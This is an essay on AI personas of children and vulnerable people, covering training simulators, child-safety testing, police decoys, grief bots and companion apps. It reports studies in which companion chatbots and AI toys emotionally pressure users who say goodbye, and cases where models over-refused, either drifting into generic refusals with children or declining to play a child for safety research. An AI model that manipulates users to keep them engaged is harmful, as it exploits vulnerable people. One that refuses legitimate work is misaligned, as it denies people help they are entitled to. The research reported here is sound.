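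Many liberals reject the idea that immorality alone can justify punishment. History supports them, since legislators once used this idea to defend laws against homosexuality. Danaher knew that his argument was open to this objection and did not present the argument as conclusive. In a 2019 article, he considered whether childlike robots might work as treatment. He doubted that anyone could test the treatment properly and thought that this left a case for restriction. This position is more cautious than that of Desbuleux and Fuss's description of him as an advocate of open experiment.

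In Desbuleux and Fuss's summary, another legal philosopher, Litska Strikwerda, argues that the law should ban childlike sex dolls and robots unless evidence shows that they protect children, because sex with them lacks equality and reciprocity and so undermines respect for others. But sex with an adult doll also lacks reciprocity, and few people want to ban that. Desbuleux and Fuss also point out that bans hinder the research that could supply the evidence she demands.

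Morgan Luck's *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009) points out that most people accept video games in which players commit murder but would be appalled by one in which they molested children, even though neither game has a real victim. Luck argued that we must either find a morally relevant difference or treat the two alike, and he found none of the usual explanations convincing. The same puzzle applies to chatbots, since users can kill a persona in a crime story without alarming anyone.

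Some philosophers answer that virtual molestation is itself child pornography, while virtual murder only depicts a crime. Christopher Bartel made this argument in 2012 and added that such pornography is wrong because it makes inequality sexually exciting. Rami Ali's 2015 answer is more useful for chatbots. He argued that we should compare acts with similar purposes. Killing in a war game usually serves the contest or the story, and a game that existed only so that players could enjoy a realistic murder would also repel many people. Similarly, a story can include child abuse for a serious purpose.

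On this view, the purpose of the scene is what matters. A user who seeks sexual enjoyment from a child persona wants the sexualised child, whereas most people who play a gangster want the plot or the challenge. Purpose can be hard to judge from a transcript, but this still seems the best explanation of why a platform can allow fictional murder and refuse sexual role-play with a child persona without contradiction.

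### A criminal ban and a company's refusal

A criminal ban can send people to prison, so those who propose one should have to show good evidence that the conduct endangers children, or show a harm that doesn't depend on that evidence. They should also have to define the offense narrowly enough to exclude novelists and survivors. A ban on realistic images meets this standard because the images draw on real children's faces and abuse and take up investigators' time. A ban on private text about an invented child doesn't meet it on present evidence, and would also face constitutional limits in the United States.

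A company needs much less justification to refuse sexual role-play with child personas, because a refusal, like a publisher's rejection of a manuscript, punishes nobody. The company can act on a moral judgement that many of its customers don't share, or a risk that it can't measure.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to refuse this role-play, because if it works as a substitute for abuse, refusing may leave some children in more danger. Companies should still refuse, because a companion app is a terrible place to find out whether it works. Lievesley and colleagues propose testing fictional material inside existing treatment programmes. Even Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who reject the idea that AI abuse images are harmless, leave room for research on carefully controlled synthetic material that doesn't depict or derive from real children. Therapists in such a trial could choose suitable patients,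 watch for warning signs and stop if they saw any. A company running a companion app doesn't know whether a user lives with children, has a commercial reason to keep him talking, and would probably never learn that he had gone on to abuse someone.

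## When is a child or vulnerable persona useful?

A company that refuses sexual role-play with child personas can still allow them for other purposes. Police officers practise interviewing simulated victims, crisis counsellors practise with simulated teenagers, and researchers have one model play a child to see how another treats it. The evidence is strongest for interview training, which researchers have tested in controlled trials.

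### Practising interviews with abused children

In almost 70% of suspected cases of child sexual abuse, the child's statement is the only evidence, according to research cited in *A Mega-Analysis of the Effects of Feedback* (Pompedda, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Young children are suggestible, so an interviewer's wording can change their answers. A child whom nobody touched can say yes to "Did he touch you?" For decades, guidelines have recommended open questions, such as "What happened next?", which let the child answer from memory, but interviewers keep asking closed ones. They rarely learn from their mistakes, because in a real case nobody can tell them afterwards what happened.

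With a simulated child, the trainer knows what really happened to the child. In Avatar Training, the system behind most of these trials, the trainee talks to a video of a child aged four or six. Each avatar has a fixed set of memories, and half of the avatars were not abused. A human operator listens to each question and classifies it, and the software picks a recorded reply using probabilities taken from research on real children. For example, a four-year-old avatar says no when the trainee asks about something outside its memories, but if the trainee repeats the question, it switches to yes half the time. A trainee who keeps repeating a question can therefore produce a false accusation. A few minutes later, the operator explains what really happened and reviews some of the trainee's good and bad questions.

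Pompedda, Zhang and colleagues pooled nine studies of this system, with 394 students, psychologists and police officers. They measured the share of "recommended" questions, meaning open invitations to talk and follow-ups on things the child has already mentioned. With each additional interview, that share rose about five percentage points more among people who received feedback than among those who did not.

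Showing that the skill carries over to real children is harder. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* (Kask, Pompedda and colleagues, 2022) examined transcripts of interviews by 17 Estonian police investigators in actual abuse cases, comparing 24 interviews from before the officers had trained with feedback with about a dozen from afterwards. Suggestive questions fell from about six per interview to two, and the children were no less likely to report abuse. The result is encouraging but fragile, because the officers chose which transcripts to hand over and the study lost so many participants that the researchers had to drop their planned comparison between groups.

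The table lists this study with three others. Kask and colleagues describe the study with teachers, and the review *Extended reality (XR) in psychosocial and forensic interventions* describes the one with Japanese students. In the third, *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Mock Investigative Interviews with Adult Witnesses*, Tohvelmann and Santtila (2026) used avatars of adults.

| Trainees | Whom they interviewed in the test | Share of open or recommended questions |
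|---|---|---|
| Estonian police | Real children | 48% before, 59% after |
| Teachers | An adult playing a child | 13% before, 50% after |
| Japanese students | Child avatars | 31% before, 56% after |
| People trained on adult avatars | Mock adult witnesses | 49% without feedback, 67% with it |

In the study with adult witnesses, the people who asked better questions did not obtain significantly more correct details or fewer wrong ones. Measuring only the questions may therefore overstate how much a course helps an investigation.

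Trainees may also leave with false confidence. In the pooled studies, only 41.7% of people who received feedback increased their use of recommended questions by more than chance would explain, and only 18.8% reliably cut down on bad ones. People who did more interviews were more likely to improve. A police force could therefore learn very little from a certificate of attendance, so trainers should assess each person and keep supervising them afterwards.

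Professional experience does not replace that assessment. In *Experience and Long-Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, Pompedda, Segal and colleagues (2025) found that 31 Lithuanian child-protection workers interviewed the avatars no better than 35 students did. Participants who received feedback had kept their gains about four months later, although only 48 of the original 66 participants were still in the study.

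Human operators make the training expensive, so several groups have tried to replace them. *AI avatar tells you what happened* (Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues, 2023) used software to transcribe and classify the questions of 42 Japanese professionals. Those who received feedback or watched model interviews improved from their first interview to their second. But the software agreed with human coders only 72% of the time on whether a question was recommended, so some trainees probably received wrong feedback.

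Language models let trainees talk more naturally. Baugerud, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers*, trained a version of GPT-3 on 741 mock interviews and had 68 professionals question the child avatar in virtual reality. Most rated the avatar positively, but the study didn't test whether they learned anything.

A model that improvises can also ruin the exercise. If it invents an assault in reply to a good question, the trainee learns the wrong lesson. Tuggener and Niehaus's *Using LLMs in Professional Training* describes Virtual Kids, a Swiss project that limits what the model can make up. Forensic psychologists write three versions of each child's story: a true one, one that tends to confirm false suspicions, and one that is plainly false. The avatar starts with the true story, and the software switches to the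 others if the trainee asks too many bad questions. The model may invent minor details, such as a dislike of chess, but the psychologists decide what happened to the child. The project has not yet measured how much trainees learn.

### Crisis counsellors, clinicians and teachers

The Trevor Project, an American suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, introduced a simulated teenager called Riley in 2021. Time's *A Chatbot for Crisis Responders* describes Riley as a genderqueer Black teenager from North Carolina who can remember details throughout a conversation, so that trainees can practise showing that they have listened. The Trevor Project says Riley feels anxious and depressed. In December 2021 the charity added Drew, a persona with different experiences and level of risk. Trainees still did role-plays with staff.

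Riley's developers trained it on thousands of transcripts of role-plays between trainers and volunteers, according to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*. This kept real teenagers' private messages out of the training data, but it also means Riley talks the way adult trainers think a distressed teenager talks. If the trainers had a stereotype in mind, hundreds of counsellors would have practised on it. A charity can reduce this problem by writing many varied personas and asking young people who have used the service to criticise them.

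Google gave $2.7 million and lent nearly 30 employees for six months, according to Crisis Now. Two of the Trevor Project staff involved, Sam Dorison and John Callery, later founded ReflexAI, which makes similar training tools for other organisations. Time reports that Riley had helped train hundreds of counsellors, but that number doesn't show that they became better at the job.

Lilobot, a better-documented Dutch simulator, plays a nine-year-old who is being bullied at school and contacts a children's helpline. The trainee has to build rapport, clarify the story, agree on a goal, work towards it and close the conversation. If the trainee skips these steps, the child may leave the chat. The software tracks the child's beliefs, such as whether the counsellor seems trustworthy, and a language model puts the child's reactions into words. This lets trainers control the lesson while the wording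 can vary.

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) had 37 people try this version and an older one without a language model. The participants found the new version more believable, but they were graduates recruited online rather than helpline volunteers, and the study did not measure whether they became better counsellors.

Medical schools have long paid actors to play patients, and language models can now play some of these roles. Many simulated patients are vulnerable adult personas, such as someone with severe depression. Al Owayyed and colleagues describe a simulated patient for trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy. The model plays the patient from a written account of the beliefs behind the patient's problems. Trainees try to work out those beliefs by talking to the patient, then compare their answers with the account. Trainees felt they had gained more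 knowledge and confidence than with traditional methods. These feelings are poor evidence of skill, and an overconfident therapist can do harm, so a supervisor should still watch each trainee with an actor or a real patient.

Simulated pupils let new teachers practise handling a disruptive class without wasting real children's lessons. In some systems, a hidden actor controls animated pupils. In a trial published in 2020 by the education researcher Julie Cohen and colleagues, trainee teachers who had a few minutes of coaching between sessions improved much more than those who only reflected on their own performance. Like the police studies, this suggests that practising with a persona helps little unless someone tells the learner what went wrong.

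These exercises can upset people. A volunteer who has lost a friend to suicide may find a suicidal persona unbearable, even though she knows it is software. Trainers can warn her about the subject beforehand, let her stop at any point and talk with her afterwards. They shouldn't make every persona cheerful, because she will need to cope with the same conversation with a real person.

### Simulated children in safety tests

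Researchers can't test a chatbot by asking real ten-year-olds to tell it that they want to hurt themselves. Adults can pose as children, as they did in the Character.AI test, but this is slow. A language model can play a child in hundreds of conversations and follow the same plan with every chatbot.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on how they treat children aged 7 to 11. In part of the study, a model played a child in 100 scenarios and asked five questions in each. In one scenario, the child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps asking what it means. Another model graded every reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitable language.

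The replies often got worse as the conversation went on, with scores falling by up to almost one point. This was mainly because models fell back on generic refusals and became less supportive, not because they gave out more harmful content. Telling a model the child's age raised its scores but did not significantly slow this decline.

KORA, a project that measures child safety in AI, applied the same idea to finished products. In its *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a model playing a child talked to 11 popular apps, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. Seven of the apps coached the child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties. KORA held only four conversations per app on each risk, so the overall result is more reliable than any one app's score on a single risk such as grooming. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that, in an earlier test, scores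 rose by 26 points on average when KORA told the models they were talking to a child of a specific age.

But a simulated child may not talk like a real one. Arif and colleagues had three people judge 100 of the simulated child's messages, and the judges rated 70% as clearly child-like, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not child-like. Such errors could bias the results in either direction. A chatbot may mistake an unusually articulate simulated child for an adult and do worse than it would with a real ten-year-old, while an exaggeratedly childish one makes the test too easy. KORA acknowledges this limit too. The best remedy would be to compare the simulated messages with real ones, and Herlin has asked AI companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products.

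The work also depends on models that can play children. Arif and colleagues had to modify their model before running the test because it sometimes refused to write a child's questions on sensitive subjects. If every model refused such roles, it would be harder to find out which chatbots are dangerous for children.

### Police decoys

In 2013 the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes used Sweetie, an animated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines, to find men who pay children to perform sexual acts on webcam. Staff ran Sweetie's conversations, and in ten weeks they identified about 1,000 men in 71 countries and passed their details to the police.

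Sweetie exposed a gap in the law, because many countries punished sexual approaches only when the child was real. Prosecutors can sometimes charge the suspect with an attempt instead. In 2019, the Netherlands expanded its grooming offence to also cover approaches to an adult posing as a child or to a virtual character.

Some American police officers now use AI to make photographs of themselves look younger. The Advocate's *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that police in Hartford put three altered pictures of a detective in an online advertisement. They arrested three men who arranged to meet her after she told them she was 15. A Hartford lieutenant said that using a real child's picture would be unethical. In a Texas case that used the same technique, a man who went to a park to meet a "13-year-old" received a ten-year sentence after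 a trial.

Defendants in these cases may plead entrapment. American courts mostly ask whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Mike Lawlor, a criminal justice professor and former prosecutor, told The Advocate that police may lawfully lie about their age online, but may not talk someone into a crime he would not otherwise have committed. English courts ask whether the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law. Under either test, it matters who first mentioned sex and whether the suspect tried to end the conversation.

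These questions become harder when a model writes the messages. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* revealed that the company Massive Blue was selling AI-run personas to American police departments for hundreds of thousands of dollars. One persona, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, is a shy 14-year-old boy called Jason who has trouble talking to girls. The product had led to no known arrests by the summer before 404 Media's article appeared.

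An officer can explain in court why she sent a message, but nobody can reliably explain why a language model sent one. The same model might also answer differently if the defence ran the conversation again. It could turn an ambiguous chat sexual because many chats in its training data went that way. Police can reduce these risks by having an officer approve every message, ensuring that the persona gives its age early and never raises sex first, and keeping the complete conversation and the model's instructions. Officers must also find out how old the other person is, since a 15-year-old might well start talking to the persona.

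Another danger is that police will use the personas on people they have no reason to suspect. Massive Blue's product scans social media for possible suspects, and its personas also target "college protesters". Requiring officers to have grounds to suspect a specific crime before a persona contacts anyone would prevent much of this.

Private stings are much harder to justify. OECD's *AI-Generated Minor Persona Used to Expose Suspected Pedophile in France* (2026) describes a streamer who used AI to give himself the face and voice of a teenage girl and drew a 66-year-old former sports teacher into explicit conversations. Police detained the man. The suspicion may be well founded, but streamers gain viewers when conversations become more shocking, and they can name the wrong person or warn a real offender before police have secured the evidence.

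### Fiction, memory and grief

Novelists can use a persona to try out a child character. A writer might ask the model to answer as her 11-year-old narrator, to find out whether the girl would plausibly notice that her father is in debt. The model may produce a stereotypical child, either adorable or wise beyond her years. The writer can give the model more background, reject unconvincing answers and show the chapter to someone who knows children of that age.

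Survivors of abuse also write about childhood, and they can't tell those stories without mentioning the abuse. A model can help a survivor put events in order, or play her as a child so that she can say what she needed to hear back then. Neither use requires a sexual scene. If the model refuses as soon as she mentions abuse, she could feel ignored again, as she was by adults who didn't want to know.

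In 2022 the artist Michelle Huang gave GPT-3 entries from her childhood diaries and talked to the younger self it produced. In a related therapy technique, imagery rescripting, patients imagine a traumatic memory and change what happens, for instance by having their adult self protect the child. In a trial of 155 adults with childhood trauma, published by Boterhoven de Haan and colleagues in 2020, this treatment greatly reduced symptoms. But a trained therapist led those sessions, and a chatbot playing the child might blame the adult for not coming sooner. It is safer for someone with severe trauma to try this with a therapist. Anyone who does it alone should be able to choose the subjects and stop the persona at once.

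Some parents have chosen to recreate a dead child. In 2020 a South Korean television documentary showed Jang Ji-sung meeting a virtual version of her daughter, who had died at seven. Jang said afterwards that it had been a happy time. In the United States, the parents of Joaquin Oliver, who was killed at 17 in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, had an AI version of him made. The journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it about gun violence in 2025.

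The parents' consent separates these projects from the bots that strangers made of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, but the child never agreed. One parent may want the persona while the other can't bear it, and a younger sister may grow up with a brother who never gets older. In a 2024 paper on simulations of the dead, Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed that only adults should use them, that the people who talk to them should also have to consent, and that companies should provide a dignified way to retire them. For a persona of a child, it would also be sensible to require both parents to agree where possible, and to keep the persona private by default.

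Another problem is that a public persona can express opinions the child never held. Oliver's parents may well know what he would have thought about guns, but the words in the interview were not his. Viewers should learn this at the start, and the family should limit the persona to views they have some evidence the child held.

### Who should have to prove their identity?

Most of these uses don't need the persona to say anything sexual, so a limit on sexual content is enough. The helpline trainee needs a persona of a bullied nine-year-old, and the novelist needs one of a girl who worries about money. If companies required a professional licence, they would shut out volunteers, writers and bereaved parents, who don't have one, and a licence wouldn't prove that the people who do have one mean well.

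Interview training is more difficult because a simulated victim has to describe abuse, and a general chatbot can't check whether a user is a police trainee. The chatbot can still offer much of the benefit, since a trainee can practise the same open questions on a simulated child who saw a playground fight. Simulations of sexual abuse belong in a separate product for verified users, where psychologists write the victims' accounts in advance and a supervisor can review the sessions.

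Police decoy operations should require legal authority as well as verification, because the person talking to the decoy doesn't know that the child is invented and may go to prison for what he says. Safety researchers need authorisation when a test could produce illegal material, but an ordinary content limit is enough for a study of how chatbots answer a child's questions about bullying.

Where verification is necessary, it would be easier to check organisations than individuals. A police force or a training college can vouch for its trainees, decide which simulations they need and close their accounts when they leave.

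## How do childlike or needy personas affect the people who talk to them?

Someone may talk to a childlike or needy character on a companion app every evening for months, whereas a trainee practising with a simulated child stops when the exercise ends. The character's apparent youth or distress could affect how much users trust it, how much they tell it and how easily they log off. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly in adults and over a few minutes.

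### Childlike features and trust

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that certain infant features, such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks, make adults want to look after whoever has them. Researchers call these features the baby schema. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, a review of the idea, describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs of babies to make the features more or less pronounced. People found the babies with more pronounced features cuter and felt more motivated to care for them. Kittens, puppies and even objects can produce similar responses, according to *Kindchenschema and cuteness elicit interest in caring*. Adults also see children with less mature faces or voices as more helpless.

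A designer can give an AI character childlike features by changing a drawing. In *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, Zhang and Liu (2026) showed 346 Chinese students a picture of an AI system that was either cute or less cute. The students estimated the chance that the system would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five. They put it at 63% for the cute avatar and 72% for the less cute one. They also rated the cute avatar as warmer (4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and about equally competent.

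People therefore expected the cute system to be less willing to harm someone, although its picture didn't show how it made decisions. Warmth didn't explain the difference, because students who saw an avatar as warmer thought it was more likely to divert the trolley. They may have expected something cute to be passive.

The evidence about trust is only indirect. In another of Zhang and Liu's experiments, a babyfaced person seemed warmer than a mature-faced one but not significantly more trustworthy. They cite earlier research, though, in which people trusted cute avatars more and forgave their mistakes more easily. If that applies to AI companions, a user might excuse bad advice from a childlike persona, or not wonder what the company behind it does with their messages. Nobody seems to have tested whether a childlike voice makes a companion's users confide more or stay longer.

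### Confiding in a character that confides in you

When one person reveals something private, the other often does the same, and chatbots can prompt this too. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes experiments by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues in which people revealed more about sensitive subjects to a chatbot that talked about itself, and felt closer to it.

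Users can feel less close to a chatbot when it reveals too much about itself. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 university students one short, scripted session with an AI counsellor. Depending on the version, the counsellor looked like a machine or a person, and it said nothing about its own experiences, a little, or a lot, including deep emotions. Students felt closer to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little than when it disclosed nothing or a lot. They generally felt closer to the human-looking counsellor, and trusted it more, the more it disclosed.

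Many AI companions have human faces, so their stories of loneliness or grief may affect users more than the same words from a plain text box. But Jang and colleagues measured what students thought of the counsellor, not how much they told it. The students were also meeting the counsellor for the first time, and people find deep confessions odd at a first meeting even when they come from another person.

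The exchange is unequal because the user reveals a real secret in return for an invented one. A company may keep the user's messages and train models on them. Many users wrongly believe that health-privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot, according to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls*. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) found that using a chatbot for companionship was associated with lower well-being among people who disclosed a lot. About 61% of the high-disclosure conversations contained emotional distress, and 18% mentioned suicidal thoughts. However, people who feel worse have more reason to confide, so the chatbot may not have caused their lower well-being.

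### The robot that asked to stay on

The best-known experiment on a machine that expresses a need appears in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). In it, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

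In one experiment, 85 people could choose whether to switch off a robot. For 43 of them, the robot said "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Those who switched it off waited ten seconds on average if it had objected and just under five if it hadn't.

Thirty of the 43 people still switched it off. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing the wrong button, or said they had a free choice.

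The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The chatty version said it was looking forward to its birthday, with cake and "many, many presents", which made it rather childlike, while the businesslike version stuck to the task. The robot's sociability made no significant difference to whether people left it on, but with only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot suddenly said it was afraid. Much of that delay may have been surprise rather than sympathy.

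### What companion apps say when users leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations with three companion chatbots, and in over half of the longest ones. The app can detect from a goodbye that the user is about to leave.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

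| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The differences between apps show that companion apps don't have to plead with their users.

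Most of the manipulative replies did not depend on a needy character. The most common kind told users they were leaving too soon. Replies implying that the user's departure would hurt the character made up 21% of the manipulative ones, or 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

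| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
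| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Pleading need kept people 26 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. This was the smallest increase of the five tactics, and the pleading made many readers want to quit. Hinting at more to say kept people longest and annoyed them least, so a company that removed only the obvious begging would leave the most effective tactic in place.

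In this experiment, curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led some people to send a few more messages telling the chatbot off. Many people were just being polite. The researchers classed 54% of those who answered the plea of need as responding courteously, often while repeating that they were leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

These participants had known the character for 15 minutes and were doing a paid task, so they had little to feel guilty about. People may need a longer relationship with a character before they feel guilty. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but De Freitas and colleagues did not run that comparison with the plea.

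Teenagers' accounts suggest that some users feel guilty about hurting a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. One user described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew it wasn't real. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and dependence, so their collection can't show how common such guilt is, but the second account shows that knowing a character is artificial doesn't always prevent it.

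### Toys and friends of the child's own age

Young children may not share that knowledge. In a 2012 study by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 played with a humanoid robot until an experimenter put it in a closet despite its objections. Most of the children said afterwards that the robot had feelings and could be their friend. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children did, but more than half of them still treated the robot as a social being with a mind.

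Companies now sell soft toys and small robots that use a language model to talk with children. Some present themselves as a friend of about the child's age. Unlike dolls with recorded phrases, these toys can answer questions, remember the child's name and continue yesterday's game.

A patient partner can help a child who finds other people difficult. Brian Scassellati and colleagues reported in 2018 that 12 autistic children who used a social robot at home for half an hour a day over a month got better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot wasn't there. The trial was very small and had no separate control group, and caregivers took part in the sessions, so the robot may not account for all of the improvement.

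Older children describe similar benefits. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a boy they liked him. Another found it easier to describe panic through role-play than to explain it directly to someone. A companion that seems to be the user's age may suit this kind of practice better than one that sounds like a teacher.

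A needy persona can also help a child learn. In a Japanese classroom experiment published in 2012, Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe had children aged three to six teach English verbs to a robot that made mistakes, and teaching it helped the children learn the verbs. The children could give the robot the help it needed in a few minutes, and it needed nothing from them after the lesson.

A child who is attached to a toy friend can lose it if the company that runs it closes. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10, would probably stop working. Parents had to explain to their children why they were about to lose a friend. Embodied later worked on a way for owners to keep their robots running, but most toy makers have no such plan.

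**Disclosure.** A child may tell a friend things they would hide from an adult, such as that they wet the bed or that their father drinks. A toy with a persona of the same age encourages the child to see it as that kind of friend, but the company may store the conversation and let a parent read it. Sometimes an adult ought to know what the child said, for instance if someone is hurting them. Even so, the child should understand beforehand who may hear or read what they say.

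When children pretend that an ordinary teddy bear has feelings, they decide what it feels. An AI bear can say that it isn't tired when they put it to bed, or that it doesn't want them to go. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported in November 2025 that some of the AI toys it tested acted dismayed when told that the tester had to leave. Children who half believe the toy is alive will find this dismay harder to ignore than the adults in the goodbye experiments did.

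A toy friend that is always available and never asks for a turn is also poor practice for friendship, because real six-year-olds get bored and argue about the rules. Designers could make the toy disagree more and suggest games that need another child.

### California's ban on companion chatbots in toys

California responded with a temporary ban on making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867*, and the Senate agreed to the final version 39 to 0. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The text gives no start date, so under California's usual rule it should apply from 1 January 2027. It expires on 1 January 2031.

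California's ban on companion chatbots in toys does not depend on whether the toy sounds like a child or acts hurt when its owner leaves. It defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with, so a companion chatbot in a tablet app remains legal, subject to the state's other rules. Like most state laws on companion chatbots, the ban covers only chatbots that seem human and can keep up a relationship, so a talking dinosaur that forgets each conversation might also remain legal.

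Supporters relied partly on evidence about other products. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, describes the death of Sewell Setzer, who used an app rather than a toy. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* is more relevant because it refers to tests in which toys discussed sexually explicit topics. Padilla, who wrote the bill, also cited Common Sense Media research that he said found AI toys share inappropriate material and erode privacy.

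The main objection to a ban is that it removes good toys along with bad ones. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill was too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. A narrower law could have banned sexual content and pleas for the child to stay, and limited what toys record.

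The pause is reasonable for young children, because they can't judge what the toy is and will lose little by waiting four years. It is harder to justify for 15-year-olds, who can still talk to AI companions on their phones. A pause is useful only if someone studies the toys in the meantime, and the law doesn't require or fund any research.

### When is need part of the character?

Fiction has many needy characters, such as a lonely ghost who begs a traveller to stay until morning, and a game would be dull if no character ever wanted anything. De Freitas and colleagues call a reply manipulative if, after the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving, it appeals to a particular emotion and tries to override that decision by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

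This definition is a good start, but it can also cover ordinary drama. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. If one was a possessive vampire, its fans might have wanted it to grab the user's arm. Some of the 37% may therefore have been characters behaving as they were meant to, although that can hardly excuse a plea from an app's default friend.

Outsiders usually can't see a company's intentions, but they can observe what its characters do.

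| What to check | Ordinary characterisation | Probable manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| When the need appears | Throughout the story | Mainly when the user tries to leave, cancel or spend less |
| Whom the character appeals to | The role that the user is playing | The user, about their own time, money or friends |
| What would relieve the need | An event in the story | More time in the app, or a purchase |
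| What follows a second goodbye | The character lets the user go | The appeal continues or becomes stronger |
| Which characters do it | Those written as needy | Many unrelated characters on the same platform |

No single sign is enough to show that a persona is manipulating the user. A persona playing a friend is just being polite if it says "I'll miss you" when the user says goodbye. The case for manipulation is much stronger if it repeats this after a second goodbye and adds that the user's real friends don't care. The clearest sign is when a persona brings up money, such as the user's plan to cancel a subscription, because a fictional character like a ghost in a ruined castle would have no reason to know about it.

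Testers can check whether a character appeals to loneliness in order to keep users from leaving by sending it 200 goodbyes and 200 changes of subject. If the character mentions its loneliness in 30% of its replies to both, loneliness is probably just part of the character. If it does so in 40% of its replies to goodbyes and 5% of its other replies, the appeal is tied to the user's departure. De Freitas and colleagues recorded only the replies to goodbyes, so their data can't be used for this comparison. They also didn't test what happens when users try to spend less.

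A company's characters may beg even if nobody told them to, since a model can pick up such lines from romantic fiction, a creator's description or training that rewards long conversations. The user feels the same pressure in each case. The remedy depends on the cause, because a platform can edit one clingy persona but has to change its instructions or training if hundreds of cheerful ones plead too.

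Adults may enjoy a jealous or desperate character and resent a platform that makes every character well adjusted. The drama can stay within the story. For example, an AI playing a ghost can beg the user's character, a traveller, to stay, and still say goodnight when the user says they have to go to bed.

### Months of use and vulnerable users

Companion users may talk to the same character for a year, but the experiments on robots, goodbyes and self-disclosure each lasted less than an hour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues that harm from companions builds up over many exchanges, as users dwell on their distress and a chatbot keeps confirming their beliefs. The effect of a persona's neediness could also build up, with each plea making the next goodbye slightly harder. Users might equally tire of the pleas and leave.

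A longer trial followed 981 people for four weeks and varied what they discussed with a chatbot and whether they typed or spoke. Neither significantly affected loneliness or emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial did not vary how childlike or needy the chatbot was.

None of the studies focused on the people most likely to be at risk, such as people with dementia, adults with intellectual disabilities or people who had recently lost a partner. The goodbye experiments used ordinary American adults, and the studies of the robot, the cute avatars and the AI counsellor relied mostly on students. Colorado's rule on simulated emotional dependence protects only minors, so it does not cover vulnerable adults either. The sellers behind fake influencers with Down syndrome clearly believed that apparent disability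 attracts customers, but nobody seems to have measured whether a persona's disability makes people spend more.

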